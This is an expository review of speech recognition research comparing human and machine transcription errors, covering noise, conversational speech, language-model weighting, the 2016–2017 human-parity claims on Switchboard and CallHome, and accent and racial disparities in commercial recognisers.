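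*Experiments on context awareness and phone error propagation in human and machine* (Juneja and Hasegawa-Johnson, 2013) removed the weakness in the nonsense comparison by giving people and a recogniser the same recordings. Nine speakers read strings of random words, such as "finally especially dad learn I hand", from lists of 1,000 to 8,000 words. The listeners could consult the list on a screen, so they had the same set of possible words as the machine. In quiet, people got 4.5% of words wrong with the longest list, while the machine got 17.2% wrong with the shortest, even after adapting to the recordings. When the researchers added hiss with a tenth of the power of the speech, the machine's error rate rose to 56.1%. People made fewer errors when the hiss was as powerful as the speech than the machine did when the hiss was a hundredth as powerful.

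These error rates don't show which wrong words the machines chose, so they test the drift towards probable words only indirectly. But Juneja and Hasegawa-Johnson found that after the recogniser got one speech sound wrong in quiet, its chance of getting the next one wrong was 29 percentage points above its usual rate. A recogniser of this kind has to output words from its dictionary, so if one distorted sound makes it pick a different word, it also outputs the rest of that word's sounds. The listeners showed a rise of 15 points, but they made so few errors that this could have been chance.

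A more direct example comes from a reader's comment on *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a 2013 post on the linguistics blog Language Log. The reader, Dan Lufkin, dictated 100 standard test sentences to a commercial program, which got 11 of the 777 words wrong. In four of the errors, the program wrote a word that sounds the same as the right one. For example, it wrote "so a button on" for "sew a button on" and "through" for "threw". The program can't tell such words apart by sound, so it has to choose using its language model, and in both cases it chose the more common word. Only one person's dictation was tested, but these are the kind of errors predicted.

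### When the sound changes

For car noise, the experimenters recorded the inside of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour and added it to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* that people had read in a quiet room. At the loudest noise setting, the speech had ten times the power of the noise, a ratio of 10 decibels (dB). The noise made practically no difference to the twelve adults in the listening test, which Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition*. After the researchers corrected the listeners' spelling, the error rate was 1.0% of words with no added noise and 1.1% at 10 dB.

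At 10 dB, the machine's error rate was 12.8% with an adaptation method and over 40% without it. The method used a few seconds of noise without speech to change the acoustic model so that it resembled one trained in the car. Because adaptation reduced errors without making the speech any clearer, most of the errors made without it came from the difference between the training and test recordings.

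A change of microphone had a similar effect. The best system in a 1995 evaluation got 6.6% of words wrong with a microphone close to the mouth and about 24% wrong with a cheap one on the desk, despite extensive adaptation. The rate for a committee of three listeners rose from about 0.4% to 0.8%, so the machine went from 16 times the human error rate to 30 times. The gap also widens when the machine is compared with individual listeners, from about 4 times their error rate to 11 times, based on the rates of 1.5% and 2.2% that Deshmukh and colleagues give.

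Meyer, in *What's the difference?*, separated the effect of training from the difficulty of the noise itself. He tested ten listeners on strings of digits in noise, along with two versions of the same recogniser. One had learned only from clean recordings, and the other from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. At 5 dB people got 0.6% of the digits wrong, and the version with clean training got 82% wrong. Meyer then estimated how loud the speech had to be, relative to the noise, for each to get half the digits right:

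| | Speech level for 50% correct | Gap to people |
|---|---|---|
| People | −10 dB | – |
| Recogniser trained on clean and noisy speech | 0 dB | 10 dB |
| Recogniser trained on clean speech | 11 dB | 21 dB |

The human threshold is partly extrapolated from an earlier study. Even so, changing the training recordings closed about half of the gap, and the other half remained when the machine had been trained on similar noise.

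Meyer's results also show that "different from the training data" is too vague to predict failures precisely, because it doesn't specify which differences matter. The recogniser with mixed training was trained on babble and car noise but not on airport or station noise. With speech and noise equally powerful, it got 45% and 43% of digits right in the familiar noises and 52% and 46% in the new ones. So new noise did no obvious harm, although some noises may be easier than others. Its worst result was 38%, in underground-train noise. It had been trained on that noise, but the test recordings had passed through a filter that imitated a telephone line. People got 96% right in the same condition. The recogniser's measurements of the sound were evidently more sensitive to the filter than to the type of noise.

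### Why conversation was so difficult

On conversational speech, the best recogniser in Lippmann's survey got 43% of words wrong and people got 4% wrong, though later measurements have put the human figure in doubt. Part of the difficulty may be that people choose their words less predictably in conversation than in newspaper writing, but part of it is the way they say them. Lippmann reports an experiment by Mitch Weintraub in which speakers held telephone conversations and later read transcripts of them aloud. A recogniser got 52.6% of words wrong in the original speech and 28.8% in the read version. A language model gives the same word sequence the same score both times, so the difference of nearly 24 points must come from the sound.

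Speech recognisers could make many errors even when they were trained on the kind of speech they were tested on. In *Studies in Acoustic Training and Language Modeling Using Simulated Speech Data*, McAllaster and Gillick (1999) trained a recogniser on about 30 hours of real telephone conversations, and it still had an error rate of 48.2% on other conversations. To find out why, they used the acoustic model in reverse to generate artificial speech data. The error rate was 4.3% when this data followed the pronunciations in the recogniser's dictionary, but 41.3% when it followed the pronunciations that phoneticians had written down while listening to the actual calls.

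Most of the errors therefore came from pronunciations that weren't in the dictionary. In 72 minutes of conversation, speakers said the word "that" 328 times and pronounced it in 117 different ways, while the dictionary listed two. A recogniser that builds each word from a short list of pronunciations should do badly with casual speech, however many hours of it are used in training. This failure could also have been predicted from the design, but only by looking at the dictionary, which isn't part of the formula.

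### Weakening the language model

If recognisers depend on probable word sequences, their errors should increase as the language model gets worse. The speech engineer Chin-Hui Lee and his student I-Fan Chen tested this on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* that used only its 5,000 commonest words. They kept the acoustic model and the recordings the same and changed only the language model. Language Log published the results:

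| Language model | Entropy (bits per word) | Perplexity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous two words | 5.87 | 58 | 5.1% |
| Previous word | 6.78 | 110 | 7.4% |
| Word frequencies only | 9.53 | 742 | 32.8% |
| None (all words equally likely) | 12.28 | 4,987 | 69.2% |

The post's author noticed that the log-odds of an error, the natural logarithm of WER/(1 − WER), rise almost in a straight line with the entropy H. A least-squares fit to the four points gives

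ln[WER / (1 − WER)] ≈ −6.5 + 0.6H

Each extra bit of uncertainty about the next word multiplies the odds of an error by about 1.8. This relationship reproduces all four error rates to within two percentage points.

Language Log then extended the line to a vocabulary of 26,000 equally likely words, which has an entropy of 14.67 bits. At that point the line gives log-odds of error of about 2.3, which is an error rate of about 90%. In 1978, George Doddington and Barbara Hydrick had reported an error rate of 2.3% for single words from a vocabulary of that size. If both figures are right, the machine would make about 40 times as many errors as they reported. Lee thought such a gap would point to a basic flaw in the standard approach.

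Language Log treated the 1978 result as a measure of human performance. The abstract it quotes doesn't specify whether people or a machine did the recognising, and terms such as "rejection" suggest a machine, but people are much more likely. In the 1990s the best recogniser in Lippmann's survey still got 17% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 1,000 and no grammar, so a machine with a 2.3% error rate on 26,000 words in 1978 would have been decades ahead of its time. Doddington and Hydrick had also discarded 4% of the recordings as badly spoken, which made the task easier.

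The 90% figure is much less certain, as the post warned. Single words are easier to recognise than words in continuous speech, where one runs into the next. Other curves could also fit the four points. A reader suggested a rule of thumb in which the WER grows with the square root of perplexity. It fits the points fairly well but predicts 163% for 26,000 words, which makes no sense for a task with one word per recording. The same reader objected that the experiment reached high entropy by removing context, whereas the extrapolation reached it by adding words.

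Juneja and Hasegawa-Johnson's results strongly support this last objection. To check their recogniser, they ran it on the same *Wall Street Journal* test with no grammar and got an error rate of 23.5%, or 20.0% after adaptation, compared with Lee and Chen's 69.2%. They had more training speech and didn't count confusions between homophones, but the difference is still very large. With a model based on the previous word, their unadapted rate was 5.5%. If that model had the same entropy as Lee and Chen's, a line through these two points reaches only about 39% at 26,000 words. They also used nonsense sentences to test the effect of vocabulary size directly. Going from 1,000 words to 8,000 adds three bits of entropy, but raised the error rate by only about 4 points, averaged over all noise levels. At that pace, 26,000 words in quiet would give an error rate of less than 25%. People would still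 be far ahead, but by a factor closer to 5 than to 40.

Entropy can't predict errors by itself. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, from ISIP, a speech laboratory at Mississippi State University, gives a WER of 30% for telephone conversations and 15% for newspaper sentences. Yet the conversations were easier to predict, with a perplexity of 100 to 150, compared with 200 to 250 for the newspaper sentences. The relation that Lee and Chen found holds for one acoustic model and one kind of speech, and changing the speech can matter more than changing the language model.

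### Does the machine trust the language model too much?

Recognisers of this period didn't use the formula exactly as written. Engineers raised the language model's probability to a power C, known as the language-model weight:

P(A|W) × P(W)ᶜ

They also subtracted a fixed penalty for each word, so that the recogniser wouldn't break long words into short ones. In a comment on the Language Log post, the speech researcher Vincent Vanhoucke gave 12 to 16 as typical values of C, which he described as trusting the language model 12 to 16 times more than the acoustic model. The post itself reported values as high as 30.

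There is a less alarming explanation. The acoustic model multiplies scores for slices of a hundredth of a second, as if each slice were separate evidence. Suppose a steady vowel lasts for ten slices, and each favours the right vowel by 2 to 1. The product is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1. But the ten slices are nearly copies of one another, so the true odds may be little better than 2 to 1. Taking the tenth root of the acoustic score would correct this, and raising the language model's probability to the tenth power has the same effect on which word sequence wins. On this view the weight compensates for an acoustic model that exaggerates its own certainty. (The ratios of 100 to 1 and 10 to 1 in the example of S and R are therefore ratios after such a correction.)

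Language Log and another commenter, Rogier van Dalen, both gave versions of this explanation, and van Dalen added that the exaggeration is a sign of a bad acoustic model. So he and Vanhoucke disagreed about what the number measures, but both blamed the acoustic model. Vanhoucke had seen improvements in acoustic modelling lower C by about 2.

The weight also complicates Lee and Chen's experiment. They kept the weight, C, at 15 throughout, which was the best value for the two stronger language models. With word frequencies only, a weight of 14 reduced the WER from 32.8% to 31.1%. When all words are equally likely, the weight acts as an extra penalty on every word. With 5,000 words and C = 15, each additional word adds a penalty of about 15 × 12.28, or 184 bits, so the recogniser may output one long word instead of two short ones, as in Van Dalen's example of "for an" becoming "foreign". If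 the run with no language model included this penalty, some of its 69.2% WER came from the weight setting rather than from poor acoustic recognition. Chen later ran a longer series of experiments, and Language Log added a note that the weight and the word penalty made the original experiment "less-than-ideal" for comparing people with machines.

McAllaster and Gillick's artificial speech fits the acoustic model perfectly, yet removing the language model still raised the error rate from 3.1% to 28.8%. A recogniser can therefore depend heavily on its language model even when its acoustic model matches the sound perfectly. Lee was probably still right that the acoustic models were poor. People got only 2% to 5% of words wrong in nonsense sentences, so real speech contains enough information to tell most words apart, and the models were not capturing it.

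### Tuning to the test

Some researchers thought that the field's methods were keeping it from fixing these weaknesses. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that the leading systems had been tuned for so many years that almost any really new idea would make them worse at first. Researchers who kept only the changes that lowered the WER would reject ideas that might have done better in the end. He mentioned one successful line of work that had at first raised the error rate to 130%. Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) developed the argument in a journal article with the same title.

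Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restated the earlier article's argument using a landscape in which height stands for error. A walker who only goes downhill ends up at the bottom of the nearest valley and has to climb to reach a deeper one. They acknowledged that the earlier article had focused largely on its authors' own proposals, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

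Neural networks are the obvious test case, since they took some twenty years to go from nearly matching the standard acoustic models to overtaking them. The field may have neglected them during that time because it demanded immediate improvements. But slow computers and a shortage of training speech also held them back, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the demand for quick results that Bourlard and his colleagues criticised.

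Their argument more certainly implies that published results were an incomplete guide to where recognisers would fail. Lippmann noted that recognisers tuned for one set of recordings generally did worse on others, because engineers had fitted the vocabulary, grammar and training conditions to the test. A low error rate therefore partly measured how well they had fitted the system to that test. Hermansky and Morgan complained that researchers seldom published failed experiments or pushed a successful technique until it failed, although those results would have shown where the systems stopped working.

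They also wondered how the field would have developed if researchers had worked from the start on rejecting sounds that were not words. The formula outputs the best-ranked word sequence, so it will find words in any sound unless engineers add a way to reject the input. Lippmann had reported in 1997 that many of the best recognisers could turn common background noises into well-formed sentences. Their users had to speak into a close or directional microphone, or hold down a switch while they talked.

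## At human-level accuracy, did machines make human errors?

A rough figure for human performance was good enough while machines made ten times as many errors as people, but by 2015 the gap was small enough for the exact figure to matter. IBM's recogniser had reached 8.0% on Switchboard, and *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) put the human rate at about 4%. That number came from Lippmann, who wrote that linguists and speech scientists had checked more than 14,000 transcribed words by replaying both sides of each call, examining the waveform and voting on difficult passages. But his source for the 4% was a personal communication, and Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, point out that it came with no further data. Measured against the 4% figure, Microsoft's 5.8% in 2016 was not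 parity.

### Who transcribes, and what they hear

Xiong and colleagues measured the human error rate themselves. A commercial company already transcribed dozens of hours of Microsoft's recordings each week, and the researchers added the test calls to one week's batch without comment. One person typed each transcript, and a second listened again and corrected it. Like the machine, they worked from short clips of one side of the call.

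The test has two parts of about 21,000 words each. Switchboard consists of calls between strangers, and CallHome consists of calls between friends and relatives, who talk about whatever they like. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, compared with 5.8% and 11.0% for the machine. The Switchboard difference is about 20 words, and neither difference is statistically significant.

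IBM's researchers thought people could do better, so they worked with the transcription company Appen to measure human performance more carefully. Appen chose transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcript. Three transcribers worked independently, playing the audio three or four times, and a fourth checked the results. According to Stolcke and Droppo, the transcribers could also hear the entire conversation.

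| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| Microsoft's machine, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's machine, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM took its human error rates, 5.1% and 6.8%, from a single transcriber, whom the researchers chose for scoring best on this test. IBM's machine did not reach parity on either part by these figures, though it would have on both by Microsoft's. On Switchboard, the machines' error rates were within the range for individual professionals. On CallHome, even the unchecked transcripts of the least accurate of IBM's three transcribers had fewer errors than either machine's.

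A prediction from the system's design can also succeed or fail depending on which transcribers the machine is compared with. IBM trained its recogniser on roughly 1,975 hours of speech. Only 15 of those hours came from CallHome, and nearly all the rest were calls between strangers, so the recogniser should lose more accuracy than people do when the callers are friends. The prediction fails against Microsoft's transcribers, whose error rate nearly doubles from Switchboard to CallHome, as the machines' rates do. It succeeds against IBM's best transcriber, whose error rate rises by a third while the rate of IBM's machine rises by 87%.

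IBM's figures are probably the better guide to what people can hear. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* attributes the disagreement over CallHome to omissions. Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, compared with 20 and 18 times for IBM's best. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that some of those words may have been inaudible without the rest of the conversation, but people typing under time pressure may also skip words that add little.

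Microsoft's next system reached a WER of 5.1% on Switchboard, tying with IBM's best transcriber (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017, *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*). Like the transcriber, it could now use earlier parts of the conversation, but this context helped surprisingly little. In a test with one set of acoustic models, it cut the language model's perplexity from 44.6 to 37.9 but the WER only from 6.8% to 6.7%.

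### Errors in the answer key

*Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* (2022) makes explicit that a human error rate is, strictly, the disagreement between two human transcripts, one of which serves as the reference. The rate therefore depends on how carefully both transcripts were made. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a study of similar telephone calls in which very careful transcribers differed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words and quick ones on 9.6%. So Lippmann's 4% may have been about right for very careful transcribers, whatever its source.

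Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct the Switchboard reference transcripts. Most of the corrections rejoined contractions such as "I'm", all of which a script had split into two words. Correcting the transcripts cut the measured error rate of a later IBM research system by more than a third, from 4.4% to 2.7%, and further changes to the scoring brought it to 2.3%.

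Four paid transcription services had error rates between 4.3% and 13.0% on the corrected test, though the two worst did not label the speakers, which made their scores less reliable. The services differed mainly in how much they left out. Their precision, the share of the words they wrote that were correct, ranged only from 97.2% to 97.5%. IBM's system beat them on both measures, with a precision of 98.1%, but its developers had tuned it on this test set. No commercial recogniser had a precision above 96.9%.

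### Hard speakers and common words

Stolcke and Droppo, who had both worked on Microsoft's 2016 system, compared its errors with those of the company's transcribers. They wanted to know whether machine transcripts could safely replace human ones as input to other software, such as a translation program. If the machine made unfamiliar kinds of errors, an equal error rate would be weak evidence that the replacement was safe.

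The machine usually made more errors on the speakers that people also found harder. Across speakers, the correlation between human and machine error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. If these are Pearson correlations, the human error rate accounts for 42% and 53% of the variation in the machine's error rate.

IBM suspected that the machine might have done well because it had trained on the voices of 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers. Its average error rate was lower for those 36 (5.9%) than for the other four (7.5%). But human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, showed a similar gap, with rates of 6.0% and 7.7%. The four were apparently just harder to understand. With so few new speakers, though, this comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit from familiarity.

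People and the machine also both wrote "is" for "was" and often left out short words such as "I", "it" and "and". These shared errors are weaker evidence of similarity than they seem. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) object in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* that these words are among the most common in English, so almost any transcriber would get them wrong more often than other words.

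The one clear exception was that the machine often wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" in place of a hesitation such as "uh". It did this 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while people did so four and five times. A speaker who says "uh" wants to keep talking, while one who says "uh-huh" wants the other person to continue. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people notice the difference because it matters to them, whereas the machine had no model of the dialogue. Xiong and colleagues had earlier suggested another cause, that many of the training transcripts were made hastily and labelled these sounds inconsistently.

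IBM's results make both explanations look incomplete. Its machine had learned from much the same recordings, but it made this substitution only four times on Switchboard, and too rarely on CallHome for it to be among the machine's ten most common substitutions. IBM's best human transcriber made it 11 times on CallHome. So the most conspicuous "machine" error in the parity test may have been peculiar to one machine, since another with nearly the same score didn't share it.

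Stolcke and Droppo also tested whether people could tell human and machine transcripts apart. At a 2017 signal-processing conference in New Orleans, they showed visitors the correct text of one utterance beside a human transcript and a machine transcript, and asked which was the human one. Most visitors knew something about speech processing, and the researchers told them about "uh" and "uh-huh". The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than chance. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so a true success rate of 58% remains possible. The visitors couldn't hear the recordings, and they judged one utterance at a time, which makes it hard to notice a difference in how often each kind of error occurs.

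### Two people on one telephone

Two speakers in CallHome were outliers. The machine got 37.5% of one speaker's words wrong and 64.7% of the other's, compared with 11.0% for CallHome as a whole. Each was the second person on one side of a call and spoke much less than the first. Without these two, the correlation between human and machine error rates on CallHome rises from 0.73 to 0.80.

The reason lies in how the system adapted to different voices. It computed 100 numbers describing the voice on each side of the call and supplied them to its acoustic models, a method that assumes one voice per side. When two people shared a telephone, the numbers mostly described whoever talked more, and the system used them for both speakers. A human listener notices within a word or two that somebody else is speaking.

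Anyone who knew of this assumption, and knew that relatives sometimes share a telephone, could have predicted trouble for the second speaker. There is no sign that anybody did so before the test, and the size of the failure would have been hard to predict. On CallHome, the voice description lowered the error rates of three types of network by 0.5 to 1.8 points and slightly raised that of a fourth. Losing such a small benefit can't explain an error rate of 64.7%. The wrong description may have been worse than none, or the second speakers may have been further from the receiver. The second speakers also said so little that their error rates are imprecise.

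Microsoft's machine could fail badly on second speakers and still tie with people on CallHome, because those speakers said so little that the failure had almost no effect on the overall result.

### Equal totals from different errors

Xiong and colleagues also published a breakdown of the errors, which looks less like parity than the totals do:

| | Switchboard, people | Switchboard, machine | CallHome, people | CallHome, machine |
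|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words substituted | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| Words left out | 2.7% | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.3% |
| Words inserted | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

On CallHome, the machine made more substitutions and insertions than people did (7.9% versus 4.8% combined). The total error rates were nearly equal only because people left out twice as many words as the machine.

Mansfield and colleagues found the same pattern when they rescored the transcripts, and showed that it was very unlikely to be chance. They think the machine's balance of added and dropped words comes from tuning, because engineers adjust a recogniser's tendency to add or drop words until the WER is as low as possible. Nobody tunes human transcribers this way, and they may prefer to leave a gap rather than guess. The differences were larger in the more informal speech of CallHome, where the machine left out 49% fewer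 words than people did, compared with 31% fewer on Switchboard. On CallHome it also misrecognised 80% more content words, meaning nouns, verbs and other words that carry most of the information.

The conference visitors could have been helped by a simple rule that attributes a run of errors to a person if it consists only of missing words, and to the machine otherwise. By the counts in Mansfield (2021), *ASR and Human Recognition Errors*, the dissertation behind this work, the rule is right for 3,081 of 5,213 runs, or 59%. The comparison with the visitors' 53% is rough because their task was somewhat different, but the transcripts contained a clue that most of them seem to have missed.

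The machine's substitutions also leaned further towards probable words, as one would expect from its dependence on a language model. Mansfield and colleagues measured this with surprisal. A word to which a language model gives probability p in its context has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so less expected words have higher values. They took the average surprisal of the words spoken and subtracted that of the words written:

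surprisal difference = H(spoken) − H(written)

A positive result means the transcriber wrote something more predictable than what the speaker said. Substitutions averaged 0.38 bits for the machine and 0.23 for people, so the machine's wrong words were about 30% more probable than the right ones (2^0.38 ≈ 1.30), and people's were about 17% more probable (2^0.23 ≈ 1.17).

So people also tend towards the expected word, but less than the machine does. The size of the difference is uncertain because the language model used to measure it resembled the recogniser's own and would tend to favour the recogniser's choices. The dissertation, which defines the runs of words slightly differently, gives 0.39 for the machine, which is almost unchanged, and −0.05 for people, whose tendency towards the expected word disappears.

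The gap was larger for rare words. The machine misrecognised 299 words that were missing from the vocabulary of Mansfield's language model, while people misrecognised 110. It turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise" and, in a remark about people with gaps between their teeth, "bucked teeth" into "black people". People also made substitutions, such as "college sound" for "college town" in a conversation about music, but Mansfield thought theirs fitted the real world better. WER counts "black people" as two errors, the same as leaving out "I" twice.

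Some of these errors are predictable from the system's design. Microsoft's 2016 recogniser had a vocabulary of 30,500 words and could not write any others. For the 2017 system, Xiong, Wu and colleagues expanded the vocabulary to 165,000 words, which reduced the share of spoken words missing from it from 0.29% to 0.06% on a development set. The word error rate fell only from 9.90% to 9.78%, so an engineer seeking the largest improvement in the score would have had little reason to work on rare words.

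### Predicting from a tie

A word error rate is an average over different kinds of speech. Let wₖ be the share of the test's words that belong to kind k, and let mₖ and hₖ be the machine and human error rates on that kind. If the two tie, then

Σ wₖ (mₖ − hₖ) ≈ 0

This holds for the mixture of speech in the test, but it may not hold for a different mixture. Suppose second speakers contribute 1% of the words, and the machine gets 50% of those words wrong while people get 20% wrong. Suppose also that the error rates on everyone else's words are 10.6% for the machine and 11.1% for people. The total error rates are then 11.0% and 11.2%, which is practically a tie. If second speakers instead contribute 30% of the words, as they might where families use a speakerphone, the totals become 22.4% for the machine and 13.8% for people.

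The correlation across speakers is better evidence than the tie in overall error rates, because it compares machine and human errors speaker by speaker. In 2017 it would have been reasonable to expect the machine to struggle roughly where a professional transcriber would on another ordinary call between American strangers. The CallHome results were a reason for caution even with other telephone calls, since machine and human transcripts differed more on CallHome, where the style of speech was rare in the training data.

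For speech that the test leaves out, wₖ is zero, so the machine's error rate on that speech does not affect the tie. Mansfield and colleagues note that the recordings contain little noise and that the speakers do not represent the current US population.

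## Which speakers and settings broke human-level recognisers?

Before Microsoft announced parity on Switchboard, the Chinese technology company Baidu compared a recogniser with people on accented and noisy speech. Its system, Deep Speech 2, used one neural network to turn sound into letters and a separate language model to help choose the transcript. For *End-to-End Speech Recognition in English and Mandarin*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to transcribe the same recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip of about five seconds, and the researchers scored the better transcript. Most of the workers lived in the United States.

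| Recordings | Machine | People | Machine ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences, 1992 set | 3.10% | 5.03% | 0.6 |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences, 1993 set | 4.42% | 8.08% | 0.5 |
| Audiobooks, clean | 5.15% | 5.83% | 0.9 |
| Audiobooks, harder | 12.73% | 12.69% | 1.0 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.94% | 4.85% | 1.6 |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 14.85% | 8.15% | 1.8 |
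| European accents, non-native | 18.44% | 12.76% | 1.4 |
| Indian accents | 22.89% | 22.15% | 1.0 |
| Sentences read in noisy places | 21.59% | 11.84% | 1.8 |
| Sentences with noise added later | 42.55% | 31.33% | 1.4 |

Deep Speech 2 transcribed newspaper sentences more accurately than the people it was compared with, but careful listeners would probably have beaten it. Deshmukh and colleagues' listeners had got only about 1% of words wrong on other sentences from the same newspaper.

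### Do people fail on unfamiliar accents too?

The machine did worse than the workers on all four groups of accents, including American and Canadian accents, which must have been common in its training data. Something other than accent therefore caused part of the gap, perhaps the volunteers' microphones or the sentences they read. The machine's error rate was 2.9 times as high on the Indian group as on the American group, while the workers' was 4.6 times as high, so by this measure a less familiar accent reduced the workers' accuracy more than the machine's.

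People who don't know an accent can fail about as often as a machine does. They might do better with longer clips, since five seconds gives a listener little chance to get used to a voice. The Indian recordings may also have been of poorer quality. Similar error rates don't show that people and the machine got the same words wrong, and the researchers did not examine whether they did.

A longer version of the paper, *Deep Speech 2* (2015), describes the accent scores as partly a measure of how broad the training data was. Baidu's previous system got 45% of words wrong on the Indian accents, and Baidu roughly halved that error rate by adding more accented speech to the training data and improving the network. Anyone who knew which accents the training data lacked could have predicted that the system would make more errors on them, but not that American listeners would do just as badly.

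The gap between people and the machine was clearer in noise. The longer version, which tested a slightly earlier model, includes a control in which the same speakers read the same sentences in a quiet place. The machine and the workers had nearly equal error rates there, at 3.34% and 3.46%. On the recordings from buses, cafés and streets, the machine's error rate rose to 21.79% and the workers' to 11.84%. Lippmann's survey had given good reason to expect this. A simple lack of noise in the training data can't explain the gap, because Baidu had added noise to 40% of its training clips.

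### Black and white speakers

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They matched 2,141 clips from each group by length and by the speaker's age and gender. On average, the recognisers got 35% of the Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of the white speakers' words. Microsoft's product had the lowest error rates, 27% and 15%, a few years after the company had announced human parity on Switchboard. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the Black speakers' clips, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

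Many of the Black speakers used African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciations, so either the wording or the sound could have caused the gap. Koenecke and colleagues tested both. They first checked whether the recognisers' vocabularies included the speakers' words, and found that 98% to 99% of the words from each group appeared somewhere in the machines' output. They then measured perplexity with three public language models, because the companies kept their own models secret. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' words and 55 on the white speakers' words, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Lower perplexity means the words are easier to predict, so on wording alone the Black speakers should have been slightly easier to transcribe.

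The researchers found 206 cases in which a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had said exactly the same phrase, such as "and my mother was a". The five recognisers' average error rate on these phrases was 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. Because the wording was identical, the difference had to come from how the phrases sounded.

Dialect grammar can cause errors too. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 305 on "he a pastor" and 67 on "he's a pastor". Martin and Tang (2020) studied the dialect's habitual "be", as in "they be working" (they usually work). According to a literature review, *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), both recognisers that Martin and Tang tested did worse on this "be" than on other uses of the word. But grammatical differences are much rarer than pronunciation differences. A linguist examined 150 of the Black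 speakers' clips for Koenecke and colleagues, and the average clip of 47 words had 3.5 dialect pronunciations and 0.5 features of dialect grammar. So Martin and Tang can be right that developers should deal with grammar, even though sound explains most of the gap.

Regional accents and recording equipment may have affected the comparison. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, and the interviewers in Princeville, North Carolina, where the median error rate was highest (38%), had used cassette tape. But the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest dialect features, and their median error rate of 20% was close to the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites. This suggests that the recognisers had trouble with the dialect in particular.

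In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) avoided the regional problem by using only speakers from Washington State. All of them read words in the same sentence frame, "write … today". There were only four speakers from each of four ethnic groups. In 2022, four commercial recognisers had average error rates of 20% for the African American speakers, 15% for the white speakers, 21% for the Yakama and 23% for the Chicano. The gap between Black and white speakers was much smaller than in the interviews, and IBM's recogniser had no gap.

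The researchers also linked errors to particular sounds. Some speakers pronounce "caught" and "cot" differently while others pronounce them alike, and a recogniser trained on one pattern may write the wrong word for a speaker with the other. The researchers inferred which sound had caused an error from the word the recogniser wrote. When they checked 200 errors by ear and on spectrograms, about 85% of those they had attributed to pronunciation did contain the sound in question.

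Linguists had described these pronunciations years before. Someone with their descriptions and a list of the training recordings could have predicted that the recognisers would do worse on this dialect, and even some of the words they would confuse, but could not have calculated that the error rate would nearly double. Someone who based a forecast on the dialect's unusual grammar would have identified the wrong component as the cause.

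Koenecke and colleagues thought the likely cause was too little training speech from Black speakers. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) supports this. The researchers used a classifier to find recordings in African American English and trained an existing recogniser further on them. This cut the relative disparity by 38.9%, so lack of data explains a good part of the gap, though most of it remained.

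Koenecke and colleagues used expert transcripts as the reference, so they did not measure human errors. The experts marked something as unintelligible in 16% of clips from the Black speakers' collection and 11% from the white speakers'. The Black speakers' recordings may therefore have been a little harder for people too, but leaving out the doubtful clips hardly changed the results. None of these studies tested listeners unfamiliar with the dialect.

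### Accents in recognisers released since 2021

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether larger models and more data closed such gaps. It tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, including versions of Whisper and systems from Google, Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba, on eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

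Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince* in English. It shrank significantly with release date in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, a set of Vietnamese-accented English, the best system still had a gap of 10 points. Some new systems did much worse than their predecessors on particular accents, by as much as 65 points, while standard American speech remained consistently easy to recognise.

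These averages make current products look worse than they are, because they include weak systems from 2021 and systems built mainly for other purposes, such as covering more languages. With only 16 systems, a modest improvement could also fail to reach statistical significance. But some of the latest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on scripted sentences and 20 on unscripted speech. Metzger and colleagues did not measure how well people understand the same recordings.

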